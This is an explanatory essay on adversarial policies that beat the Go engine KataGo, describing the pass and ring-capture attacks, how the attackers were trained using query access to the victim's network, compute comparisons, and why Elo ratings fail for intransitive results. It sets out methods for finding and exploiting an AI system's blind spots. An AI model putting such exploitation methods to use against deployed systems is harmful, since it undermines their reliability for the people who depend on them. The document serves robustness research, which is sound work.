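# Narrow specialists and generally weaker attackers: what "weaker" means when a weak AI beats a strong one

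## The Go program that beats superhuman engines and loses to beginners

Computer programs have played the board game Go better than any human since about 2017. In 2022, researchers at MIT, UC Berkeley, the AI safety organisation FAR AI and elsewhere trained a program that beats one of the strongest of these engines in about 97 games out of 100 but loses to people who have barely learned Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes how they made it. The program is now the best-known case of a weak AI system defeating a strong one.

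An attacker (called an "adversary" in the Go papers) is a program trained to make another program, the victim, fail. To understand how a poor player can beat a superb one, a reader needs to know some Go and roughly how the victim chooses its moves.

### How a game of Go ends

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the empty intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores a point for every intersection its stones occupy or surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second (6.5 in the matches below). The higher total wins.

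Much of the skill lies in judging which groups will survive. A group that can no longer escape capture is "dead", even while its stones remain on the board. Humans usually don't bother to capture dead stones. Once both players have passed, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, which researchers use for matches between programs, don't include this step, so nearly every stone still on the board after both players pass is counted as alive. The one exception in these matches was for stones inside an area that a simple algorithm could prove safe for the other side. One of the two attacks depends entirely on this difference in scoring.

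### KataGo

The victim is KataGo, an open-source engine by David Wu that was the strongest anyone could download when Wang and colleagues did their work. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) explains that KataGo learned through self-play, without human games. It began with random moves and played against itself, and the finished games became the training data for its next version.

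KataGo has two parts. One is a neural network that looks at a position and gives two main outputs: a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning from here. The other part is a search that reads ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. On each trip down the tree it follows, at every step, the move c with the highest total of

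V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions already examined after c, for the player whose turn it is. P(c) is the policy's probability for c, N(c) is the number of earlier trips through c, and N is the number of trips through all the alternatives. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability and which the search has seldom tried. At the end of the trip, the search adds one new position to the tree and the network evaluates it. The number of positions the program examines this way before each move is its number of visits, and KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

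During training, the search tends to find better moves than the policy's first guess, so Wu trains the policy to imitate the results of the search. Wu also trains the value to predict who won the game. The improved network then makes the search stronger.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and surpasses the best humans from about 128 visits per move. At 4,096 visits, the setting for their main result, they estimate that it is far stronger than any human. But the search relies on the network's evaluations of the positions where it stops. If the network misjudges a whole kind of position, search corrects the mistake only when it goes far enough ahead to reach the bad outcome.

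### Training against a single opponent

The attacker places stones or passes like any other player. Its advantage is gray-box access to the victim. It can run KataGo's network on any position and read the outputs, but it can't see the network's weights (the numbers set by training). Anyone with a copy of the engine can do the same. The victim also stays fixed while the attacker practises on it, so it doesn't learn from its losses.

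The attacker trains much as KataGo did, with two changes. First, it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it learns only from its own moves because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. Second, its search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. An engine in self-play can correctly assume that its opponent plays as it does, but the attacker can't. In the standard version, the search predicts the move KataGo would choose without reading ahead, so the attacker underestimates a victim that does read ahead.

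An attacker with random starting weights would lose every game against a full-strength KataGo and learn little. The researchers therefore trained it first against old, weak versions of the engine, and moved it to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. For the second of their two attackers, they then also raised the victim's visits in steps, requiring a 75% win rate before most of these increases. All this training took a fraction of the computing used to train KataGo.

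### The pass-adversary

The first attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo without search. It claims one corner of the board and scatters stones around the rest, where KataGo is far stronger. A human would consider those stray stones dead and the game over. KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. Under the rules, territory that still has enemy stones in it doesn't count, so KataGo gets no credit for its huge territory, while the attacker scores its whole corner.

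Wang and colleagues looked closely at 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three. After its last move, its value output was above 99.5% every time. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

Some people have objected that KataGo was merely following human etiquette, under which passing here is sensible. The researchers reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional human-style features, and that this family of rules was the most common one in its training. That seems right as far as it goes, since KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. But no human referee would have awarded the attacker those games, and a little search stops the trick. The standard attacker wins only about 15% of its games against KataGo with 8 visits. A version that uses more computation, simulating KataGo's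 search as well as its network, wins 88% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and the trick fails at 32 or more.

The researchers also checked that KataGo lost because it passed. They added a rule to its code that forbids passing until a pass can no longer change the result, and left the attacker unchanged. The attacker lost all 1,600 games against the modified engine.

### The cyclic-adversary

The researchers next ran the same training method against the repaired KataGo. The new attacker wins by capturing stones, which counts under any rules, so its result is much harder to dismiss. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the repaired engine at 4,096 visits. To check that it wasn't exploiting a side effect of the repair, the researchers also tried it on the original, undefended engine at the same setting. It won 973 of 1,000 games, the 97.3% win rate behind the paper's headline claim.

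A Go expert on the team annotated one of the attacker's wins, with KataGo playing Black at 1,600 visits. The attacker plays poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances is over 90%. At move 20 the attacker begins to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board, a shape that is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it stays close to the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo. KataGo's stones gradually form a ring around the square. From move 74 the attacker spends more than a hundred moves surrounding that ring from outside, using the "dead" stones inside it as part of the trap. During this time KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that somebody with a few months of Go experience might find. At move 189 it loses its last chance to do so, and it plays on for another 109 moves with no hope of recovering.

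In most such games KataGo's value output stays above 99% nearly to the end, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. Wu has suggested that KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups because information about a group's liberties spreads through the network from stone to stone, and on a ring it returns to where it started. If nothing marks the points it has already passed, the network counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the error well. Ring-shaped groups also hardly ever occur in normal play, so KataGo had little chance to learn about them through self-play. The ring is a blind spot, a kind of situation that the victim misjudges although it is strong elsewhere. Wang and colleagues had not heard of it before their attacker began to win with it.

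The 97.3% win rate was against a KataGo network from 2022. Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, and by May 2023 the original attacker could no longer beat the newest network when that network used search. But the blind spot remained, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues showed in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained new attackers that beat the improved engines, mostly with other versions of the ring capture.

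### The triangle

The attacker's wins are puzzling because it is a worse Go player than KataGo. Wang and colleagues say they would have hesitated to call a stronger program an attack, however little compute it took to train. They were looking for a failure of transitivity, the property that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors lacks this property, and Go lacks it too when this attacker is one of the players, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and human amateurs beat the attacker.

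*Human games*, a page of game records from the same team, reports that Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, played each attacker twice and won all four games. He beat the cyclic-adversary by 65.5 and 36.5 points, and the pass-adversary by 314.5 and 253.5, on a board with 361 points.

Four games played by an author of the paper are a small sample, and the attackers still used KataGo's network to predict the moves of a human beginner. The team expects that a correct model of him would not have changed much, because the attackers do badly even against some other versions of KataGo. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. The better evidence came from a public Go server, where they let the cyclic-adversary play anyone for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and ended up with a beginner's rank.

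The evidence that KataGo is stronger than professionals is indirect. ELF OpenGo, an earlier engine from Facebook, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Wu's 2019 version of KataGo was already stronger than ELF OpenGo, and the version under attack was stronger again. This argument assumes transitivity between engines and humans in order to show that transitivity fails. The conclusion is still safe in practice, because professionals use KataGo to analyse their games and the triangle only requires KataGo to be better than a novice.

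The attacker is weaker than KataGo in several senses. It took less computing to train, its network is smaller, it ranks with beginners, and it plays ordinary Go badly. These facts need not go together. A small network trained with little computing can be a good all-round player, and a program with a low rating may be bad at everything, with no speciality.

The attacker is a narrow specialist, meaning that it does well against one victim, or a small class of victims, and badly against most others. This narrowness does not by itself explain why it wins. KataGo had a blind spot, and the attacker could consult KataGo's network throughout its training, and either of those might be the reason. The pass-adversary was just as specialised after the repair to KataGo as before it, yet it went from winning almost every game to winning none, so narrowness was not enough. It was not necessary either, because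 Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong player by ordinary standards, studied the cyclic-adversary's games and then beat KataGo with the ring capture himself. Narrowness may still have made the blind spot easier to find.

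## Weaker in resources: compute, network size, games and search

Both Go attackers had fewer resources than KataGo by nearly every count, but the size of the gap depends on what one counts. The cyclic-adversary took about a seventh of KataGo's training compute and about one fifty-sixth of its training games. Wang and colleagues measure compute in V100 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day's work for a single Nvidia V100, a processor for training and running neural networks. Their figures for the two attackers and the 2022 KataGo network are:

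| | Pass-adversary | Cyclic-adversary | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (V100 GPU-days) | 20.4 | 2,223.2 | at least 15,881 |
| Training games | 91,800 | 1.01 million | 56.6 million |
| Network size | 6 blocks of 96 channels | 6 blocks of 96 channels | 40 blocks of 256 channels |
| Arithmetic operations per evaluation | 0.7 billion | 0.7 billion | 33.4 billion |
| Visits per move in the main match | 600 | 600 | no search against the pass-adversary, 4,096 against the cyclic-adversary |

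A network's blocks are its successive processing stages, and its channels are the features each stage computes for every point on the board. One evaluation by the attacker's network takes about 48 times less arithmetic than one by KataGo's. The number of blocks alone is a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic. In 2023 KataGo moved to 18-block networks, which according to Tseng and colleagues take about as much computation to run as the 40-block ones and play better for the same computation.

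An attacker can search more or less than its victim. The pass-adversary examined 600 positions per move, while its victim didn't search at all. The cyclic-adversary faced a KataGo that examined about seven times as many positions as it did, and it still won most of its games when KataGo examined 10 million per move, nearly 17,000 times as many.

### How firm the 14% is

Training the pass-adversary took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo, and training the cyclic-adversary took 14%. Both percentages depend on an estimate of KataGo's training compute. The KataGo project documents 6,730 GPU-days for the first part of the training. The rest ran on volunteers' computers, so Wang and colleagues had to estimate it from the amount of training data. By 2022 KataGo had trained on about 2.36 times as much data as in the first part, so they multiplied 6,730 by that ratio. They call the result a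 lower bound because the later data should have taken more compute to produce, as KataGo was by then using larger networks and deeper search.

Even the lower bound is uncertain. KataGo stores its evaluations and reuses them when a position recurs, which typically saves 20% to 50% of the computation in a search. If it reused far more evaluations in the volunteers' games than in the earlier ones, the estimate would be too high. The next estimate, by Tseng and colleagues, was higher, at 21,681 GPU-days for the same network. That lowers the cyclic-adversary's compute from 14% to 10% of the network's, although the attacker had not changed.

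The percentage also depends on which version of the attacker one picks. After 750 GPU-days (4.7% of KataGo's compute on the older estimate), the cyclic-adversary won 65% of its games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits. After 1,206 GPU-days (7.6%), it won 94%. The remaining 1,017 GPU-days added less than two percentage points to its win rate, so winning most games at 4,096 visits didn't require 14% of KataGo's compute. The extra compute may have helped against deeper search, since the attacker finished its training against a KataGo that searched much more deeply.

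An attack can even require no training. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can, with no network and no search. Playing White, it won 45% of its games against the original KataGo without search. It won mostly because White gets points for moving second, and it did badly once KataGo's passing was repaired or KataGo searched with as few as 4 visits. Ranked only by how little training compute it used, it would be the most impressive attacker in the paper.

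### Why so few games cost so much

The cyclic-adversary used 14% as much compute as KataGo but trained on less than 2% as many games. It used about 190 seconds of V100 time per game, compared with about 24 seconds for KataGo (on the lower estimate) and 19 for the pass-adversary.

Most of the compute goes into playing the training games, and the compute per game depends on how deeply the two players search. The pass-adversary trained only against KataGo without search, so each game took little compute, and the adversary's compute and number of games were similar fractions of KataGo's (0.13% and 0.16%). The cyclic-adversary also started against KataGo without search, but it later faced KataGo with 2 visits, then 4, then 8, and so on up to 131,072. KataGo's own self-play never used more than about 1,500 visits for a standard search.

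In the final stage, KataGo examined 131,072 positions before each move, and the attacker examined 600. More than 99% of the computation in each of those games went into KataGo's moves. When Tseng and colleagues tested a later attacker and quadrupled the victim's search to 1,024 visits, the compute that the attacker needed also rose, by slightly more than fourfold.

A large part of the 2,223 GPU-days therefore went to running the victim, KataGo. The million games are a better measure of how much practice the attacker needed. Compute is more useful for estimating what it would take to repeat the attack, since that also requires running KataGo.

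### Which training counts

Tseng and colleagues trained most of their attackers by continuing from an older one, and they count the ancestors' training as part of each attacker's compute. One attacker wins 75% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. It took 293 GPU-days of new training, less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train that version of KataGo. Including the attacker's ancestors raises the total to 3,671 GPU-days, or 9%.

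In another case, which side looks weaker in compute depends on whether the attacker's earlier training is counted. The team built a Go program around a vision transformer, a network design from image recognition, and trained it for 563 GPU-days. They then continued training the cyclic-adversary against this program until it won 78% of games, with the victim using 65,536 visits. The attacker's training took 2,632 GPU-days in total, or 467% of the victim's, and the final stretch against this program took about 410 GPU-days, or 73% of the victim's.

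The team also ran nine rounds of an arms race. In each round they trained KataGo to resist the current attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the attacker took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Yet by the team's count the final attacker used only 26% of its victim's compute, because the victim's total includes the 21,681 GPU-days spent on KataGo before the race began. Both totals also include more than 6,000 GPU-days spent on earlier attackers, since the final attacker descends from them and the victim trained against them.

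Both counts are correct, but they measure different things. The 26% compares the resources used to produce the two players from scratch. The factor of 18 compares the resources needed to find new forms of the attack with those needed to learn to stop the forms already found. An attacker can therefore use far more resources than the repair does, even if it uses only a fraction of what the victim's whole training took.

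### The borrowed network

Besides its own small network, the attacker uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Tseng and colleagues estimate that about half of the attacker's 600 visits call KataGo's network. Each of those calls takes 48 times as much computation as a call to the attacker's own network, so KataGo's network does roughly 98% of the computation behind an attacker's move.

The gap in computation per move depends on whether one counts the large network that the attacker runs alongside its own small one. With 4,096 visits, KataGo examines about 7 times as many positions as the attacker and does about 13 times as much arithmetic, counting both of the attacker's networks. If the attacker used only its own network for all 600 visits, KataGo would be doing more than 300 times as much. Leaving out the large network therefore greatly understates the attacker's computation.

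The small network had evidently learned a good part of the attack itself, so the attacker did not depend entirely on KataGo's evaluations. Tseng and colleagues took an attacker that won 81% of its games against the KataGo from the end of their arms race, which was playing with 512 visits, and switched off the attacker's search. It still won 13%. Without search, the attacker evaluates one position per move with its own network, while KataGo does more than 20,000 times as much arithmetic. We can't tell from this test how much KataGo's evaluations had helped the attacker, because switching off the search also removed the attacker's own reading ahead. The small network had also learned from games in which search, with KataGo's help, chose its moves.

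When estimating how much compute a real attacker would need, it seems better to leave out the 15,881 GPU-days spent training KataGo, since KataGo is free to download. Without that training, there would have been no network to query. But if it is included, every attacker that queries its victim has used more compute than the victim, and the measure no longer separates attacks that need little compute from those that need a lot.

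Leaving them out also means that an opponent could be superhuman without using any compute for training. Tseng and colleagues define a victim's "training-compute robustness" as the smallest amount of compute that can train an attacker to a chosen win rate, provided that the attacker uses no more compute per move than the victim. They point out that an attacker with access to the weights could copy the victim and win half its games with no training. Query access allows nearly the same thing, because the attacker could query KataGo's network for its own moves as well as for KataGo's.

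A copy of KataGo wins only half its games against the original when both search equally deeply, but the cyclic-adversary won 97% while searching less. KataGo's ordinary skill at Go can't explain that result, however easily the attacker can draw on it. Any advantage the attacker gets from KataGo's network must come largely from the information it provides about KataGo.

The definition also limits computation per move, and the pass-adversary exceeded that limit in its main match. It used about 300 KataGo evaluations for each move, while its victim, playing without search, used a handful at most. The pass-adversary's 20.4 GPU-days of training would therefore not count as a measurement of KataGo's robustness. The cyclic-adversary stays well within the limit when KataGo has 4,096 visits per move.

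An attacker with access to the victim's network can consult it without extra training, but an outsider could need a lot of training to imitate it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an attacker against a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for Go, chess and shogi. Their attacker also consulted the victim's policy as it searched. The victim was proprietary, but they had access to it because they worked at DeepMind. An outsider would first have had to train a substitute for its network. Wang and colleagues considered doing this for KataGo by training a network from scratch to predict its moves. Earlier researchers had needed tens of millions of steps of play to imitate opponents in continuous-control tasks, and Wang and colleagues expected Go to need more.

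### A cheaper player that is simply better

Suppose a more efficient training method produced a better all-round player than KataGo with a tenth of the compute. The new program would beat KataGo with fewer resources, and this would surprise nobody. This kind of case is why Wang and colleagues are reluctant to call a stronger program an attack.

After only 513 GPU-days of training, KataGo beat ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, another open-source engine, because it was better at Go. Its methods made training far more efficient than ELF OpenGo's.

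The arms race produced a milder example. The ordinary 2022 KataGo had 77% of the compute of the hardened version from the ninth round, and beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Presumably the hardened version had given up some general strength to resist the ring. The final attacker, with 26% of the compute, beat the same version in 59% of games. Both winners had less compute than the loser, but the compute figures alone don't reveal that the ordinary KataGo plays superb Go while the attacker depends on the ring.

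Wang and colleagues track compute for a more limited purpose, to exclude the trivial "attack" of training KataGo for longer than the victim or letting it search more deeply. Their attacker had a seventh of the victim's training compute and a seventh of its visits, so it didn't win by using more compute. But this gap in resources doesn't show whether the attacker is a better player, a specialist, or a poor player that happened upon a flaw. The attacker's losses to human amateurs, not the compute figures, rule out the first possibility.

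More resources might not have helped the attacker much. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the cyclic-adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own, and using more than 600 may have hurt it. Tseng and colleagues also started an attacker from a copy of KataGo's network, which gave it the network's large size and all its training. This attacker's win rate against KataGo stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other attackers had clearly improved. It might have improved later, but starting out with KataGo's skill at ordinary Go seems to have been of little use for finding the weakness.

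The transformer program provides the clearest evidence that a program trained with more compute can be the weaker player. Tseng and colleagues estimate that, after 563 GPU-days of training, it plays at about the level of the best humans when it has 32,768 visits. It also won two of three games against professionals. The cyclic-adversary had almost four times as much training but plays at about a beginner's level. Compute may be a rough guide to strength among programs that all train to play Go well, as successive versions of KataGo do. But the cyclic-adversary was rewarded only for beating KataGo, so more training didn't necessarily make it better at Go.

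## Weaker in rating: what Elo can and cannot express

The cyclic-adversary has a beginner's rank, yet it beats a program whose estimated rating is far above any human's. A rating should predict who wins, but a single number per player can't describe these results, so both figures can be roughly right.

Most ratings of Go and chess programs follow a system that Arpad Elo designed for chess players. Each player has one number, and the difference D between two players' numbers determines the first player's expected score. In a game without draws, this is the probability of winning:

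expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under Elo, the expected win rate is 50% between equally rated players, 76% with a 200-point lead, and 91% with a 400-point lead. A win rate of p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)) points. After each game the loser gives points to the winner, and an upset moves more points than an expected result. In a common version, a player gains 16 points for beating an equal and 29 for beating someone rated 400 points higher. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that if all pairs play equally often, the ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

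Only differences between Elo ratings matter, so the scale has no natural zero. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) rates a program that plays Hex perfectly on small boards at zero. Nobody has a perfect player for full-size Go, and Go ratings usually use human players as the reference.

Elo gives each player a single number, so it assumes that results are transitive. It also makes a stronger assumption, which Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) call additivity in *On the Limitations of Elo*. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 200, then A must lead C by 300. When additivity fails, Elo can rank players wrongly even if there is no cycle. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of its games against each of two others, and player 2 wins 99% of its games against player 3. Player 1 usually beats both of the others, but player 2 wins more games in total and gets the higher rating. A wrong prediction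 from Elo therefore doesn't prove that the results contain a cycle.

### A beginner's rank and 4,500 points

Go grades count down from about 30 kyu for a newcomer to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. On KGS, the public server that Wang and colleagues used, the cyclic-adversary ranked around 17 kyu. GnuGo, an old open-source program, ranks 10 to 11 kyu on the same server.

The researchers put KataGo with 512 visits per move at about 4,500 points on the scale of goratings.org, a site that rates professionals. They got there through a chain of other programs:

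1. ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins against professionals came from an early model with 80,000 visits. The researchers assume that this model would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, a lead of about 400 points. The best human had 3,845 points, so ELF gets 4,245.
2. ELF's final model is about 150 points stronger, which makes 4,395.
3. The best KataGo network of 2019 slightly outplayed that model when both had 1,600 visits. They assume the same at 80,000 visits and give it 4,395 too.
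4. Reducing that network's search from 80,000 visits to 1,600 costs about 834 points, by extrapolation. This leaves 3,561.
5. The 2022 network, without any search, won 27 of 3,200 games against the 2019 network with 1,600 visits. It is therefore about 823 points weaker, at 2,738, the level of a weak professional.
6. With 512 visits, the 2022 network gains about 1,762 points and reaches 4,500, some 655 above the best human.

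The first step counts a lead of 400 points, but 20 wins out of 20 establish only that the win rate is at least about 83%, with 95% confidence, which is worth 277 points. The later steps add up leads from different pairs of players, which is valid only if leads are additive. Wang and colleagues state this assumption. They also have a separate check on the middle of the chain, because bots running a nearly identical network without search rank among strong European players on KGS.

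Another estimate in their paper shows how much a chain can depend on where it starts. They rated the AlphaZero replica that Timbers and colleagues had attacked, and got 3,813 points starting from Pachi, an open-source program; 3,419 starting from Pachi with ten times as much search; and 3,174 starting from GnuGo. The spread of 639 points is almost as large as KataGo's margin over the best human. It arises partly because very uneven matches are hard to measure. The replica's estimated lead over the weaker version of Pachi is 1,868 points, and with that gap the weaker side would win about one game in 47,000.

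Even an error of several hundred points in the conversion can't explain the conflict between the two ratings. Wang and colleagues convert KGS grades into goratings points through the European Go Federation's scale. This puts a 17-kyu player at about 770 points, roughly 3,700 below KataGo with 512 visits. By the Elo formula, such a player would beat KataGo about once in two billion games. The attacker won 973 games out of 1,000, even though KataGo had eight times as many visits in that match.

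### Three players with one number each

A table of three players, the attacker, KataGo and a novice, is enough to show how Elo ratings fail. The attacker's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a 623-point lead. The other two leads are assumptions, with KataGo 2,000 points above the novice and the novice 400 points above the attacker.

One way to fit ratings is to average each player's leads over all three players, counting zero for itself. The attacker gets (623 − 400) / 3, or about +74. KataGo gets (2,000 − 623) / 3, or +459, and the novice gets (400 − 2,000) / 3, or about −533. No other ratings come closer to the three leads, if one measures closeness by the sum of the squared errors. They still fit badly:

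| Pairing | Lead in the example | Lead from the ratings | Remainder | Win rate in the example | Win rate from the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker against KataGo | 623 | −385 | 1,008 | 97.3% | 10% |
| KataGo against novice | 2,000 | 992 | 1,008 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Novice against attacker | 400 | −608 | 1,008 | 91% | 3% |

The ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The remainder is the same in every row because the three leads form a circle. Rating differences around a circle of three players add up to zero, since raising KataGo's rating increases its lead over the novice but reduces the attacker's lead over KataGo by the same amount. The leads in the example add up to 3,023. No choice of ratings can reduce this total, so the best fit spreads it evenly, leaving a remainder of 1,008 points in each pairing.

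The assumed gap of 2,000 points between KataGo and the novice is probably too small. A gap of 3,300 would agree better with the converted KGS rank. The remainder would then grow to about 1,440 points, and the attacker's predicted chance of beating KataGo, based on the ratings, would be less than 1%.

Ordinary Elo matches total wins rather than average leads, so a Go server wouldn't produce ratings of +74, +459 and −533. If every pair plays equally often, the attacker wins an average of 1.06 games out of two, KataGo 1.03 and the novice 0.91. The resulting ratings are about +15, +6 and −21, which put the attacker first and predict nearly even games between all three. KataGo loses its advantage because win rates can't exceed 100%. Increasing a lead from 623 to 2,000 points raises the expected win rate by less than three percentage points. The same results can therefore place the attacker above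 or below KataGo, depending on how one fits the ratings.

### The same attacker in different pools

It also depends on who plays whom. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that a fixed schedule has exactly one set of final ratings, provided that it connects all the players. They also prove that whenever the leads aren't additive, some schedules lead to different final ratings, however many games the players complete. Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect everybody. The Elo ratings can then match every lead exactly, since no triangle exists to cause a conflict. For the attacker, KataGo and the novice there are three such schedules:

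| Pairing that never takes place | Attacker's rating relative to KataGo | Novice's rating relative to KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and novice | +623 | −2,000 |
| Attacker and KataGo | −2,400 | −2,000 |
| KataGo and novice | +623 | +1,023 |

The attacker's rating can shift by 3,023 points depending on which pairings are played, even if nobody's play changes. If KataGo and the novice never meet, the novice is rated more than 1,000 points above KataGo because it beats the attacker, which beats KataGo. A schedule that mixes all three pairings gives ratings in between.

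Extra copies of a player can have a similar effect. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a program's rating rises if the pool contains many copies of an opponent it beats. With the averaging method, the attacker rates above KataGo, at +294 against +275, when the pool has three copies of KataGo and one novice. With one KataGo and six novices, the attacker comes last, just below the novices.

The KGS rank came from a pool much like the second one. Most of the attacker's opponents there were presumably human amateurs, although Wang and colleagues report that bots on the server also reproduced the ring capture. A rating based only on its 1,000 games against KataGo would have put the attacker 623 points above KataGo with 4,096 visits. That version is stronger than the one with 512, so the attacker's rating would have been above 5,100, almost 1,300 points higher than the best human's.

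Matchmaking could keep an attacker's rating near where it started, whether low or high. Many rating systems pair players of similar strength, and Hamilton and colleagues note that their result for fixed schedules does not cover such pairing. An attacker that started with a beginner's rating would meet beginners, lose often and stay near the bottom. If it started with KataGo's rating and met mostly KataGo, it might stay at the top.

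### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Balduzzi and colleagues show that the calculation for the three players works for any number. It starts with a table of every player's lead over every other. Each player's average lead becomes its rating, and the differences between these ratings are the transitive part of the table. The rest is the cyclic part, in which each player's leads and deficits cancel out. The ratings reproduce the whole table only if, for any three players A, B and C, the leads of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), by Balduzzi and other colleagues, extends the split to games between parametrised players such as neural networks and points out that a "best agent" need not exist. Most real games have both parts, according to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023).

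Go had cycles before anyone attacked KataGo. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at published results for seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program, and for Zen, an unrelated program. Three of the eight form a cycle: a version with a value network, a version with a policy network, and Zen. Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of their three pairings, just as in the example with the novice:

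| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The last column comes from their extension of Elo, in which each player has a rating r and at least one further pair of numbers, x and y. Player 1's predicted lead over player 2 is

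r1 − r2 + (x1 × y2 − y1 × x2)

The term in brackets can represent a cycle. If x and y are coordinates, and the attacker, KataGo and the novice are evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of about 34, the term equals 1,008 points in each of their three pairings. With the earlier ratings, the formula then reproduces all three leads. Multidimensional Elo also fits the results of all eight programs better than Elo does, which is not surprising because it uses three numbers per player instead of one. The method also needs results to fit, so it could not have predicted in 2021 that a program with the attacker's style would beat KataGo.

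How much of a table counts as transitive also depends on the method. Bertrand and colleagues write the table as a sum of simpler tables, or components, instead of starting from average leads. Each component has two numbers per player and only the bracketed kind of term. They prove that each is either wholly transitive or wholly cyclic, and that at most one is transitive. A table of three players needs only one component. For the attacker, KataGo and the novice, that component is cyclic, so the table has no transitive part. The 1,008 points are what remains after one way of assigning ratings, not a measure of a fixed amount of "cyclicness" in the players. With many ordinary players in the table, a transitive part would presumably appear under either method, since professionals beat amateurs and amateurs beat beginners.

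Elo can work very well when there are no cycles. *Game Arena* (2026) compares eight language models over 31,472 games and finds a strict order in the head-to-head results. Elo produces the same order as two voting methods, one of which counts how many rivals each model beats head to head. But eight models are a small pool, and presumably nobody had trained any of them specifically to beat another. A single rating can look sufficient for such a pool until a specialist joins.

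### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a way to rank players that doesn't change when somebody adds copies of a player, a property that *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) calls clone-proofness. The method uses an imagined game in which two people each choose a player from the table, possibly at random with probabilities they set, and each wants their player to have as large a lead as possible over the other's. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, neither person can do better by changing their own probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. A player's score, its Nash average, is its average lead over an opponent drawn with these probabilities. Copies share the original's probability, so adding them doesn't change the scores.

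With the attacker, KataGo and the novice, the equilibrium probabilities are 66% for the attacker, 21% for the novice and 13% for KataGo, and all three have a Nash average of zero. The tie is reasonable in one respect, since each beats one of the others and loses to the other. But it doesn't show how often each one wins, and a tiny change in results can end it. If the attacker won only 51% of its games against KataGo, all three would still tie. At 49%, KataGo would beat both opponents, its equilibrium probability would be 100%, and the novice's score would fall from zero to −2,000.

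Adding a professional makes the ranking odder. Suppose the professional is 1,000 points better than the novice, 1,400 better than the attacker and 1,000 worse than KataGo. The equilibrium then drops the novice, because the professional does better than the novice against every opponent. The attacker, KataGo and the professional tie at zero, and the novice scores −1,000, although it beats the attacker in 10 games out of 11. The attacker stays in the equilibrium because it is the only player in the table that can beat KataGo.

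Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes an adversarial view and that a user may have good reasons to prefer other weights. Other weights make sense here because general strength means average performance against the usual range of opponents. The KGS rank is therefore the better measure of the attacker's general strength, even though it doesn't predict the attacker's results against KataGo.

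Nash averaging also depends on which players are in the table. Before 2022 the table held no such attacker, so KataGo would have taken all the weight and its weakness would not have shown. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that exploitability, which measures how much the best possible opponent can win against a player, doesn't depend on which players are included. But nobody can compute it exactly for a game as large as Go, and a trained attacker gives only a lower bound.

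## Weaker in general competence: telling specialists from merely weak players

The cyclic-adversary's rank on a Go server shows that it usually plays badly, but a program that always plays badly could have the same rank. Telling the two apart takes two measures. A player's general strength is its average win rate against a stated range of opponents. Its narrowness against a particular victim is how far its win rate there differs from that average:

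narrowness = win rate against the victim − average win rate against the range

If the range is human players of all levels, an amateur who wins 60% of games against them and never beats KataGo has a narrowness of −60 percentage points. Most players score below zero against KataGo, because a top engine is harder to beat than the average opponent. An attacker that wins 97% of games against KataGo and 10% against the range scores +87.

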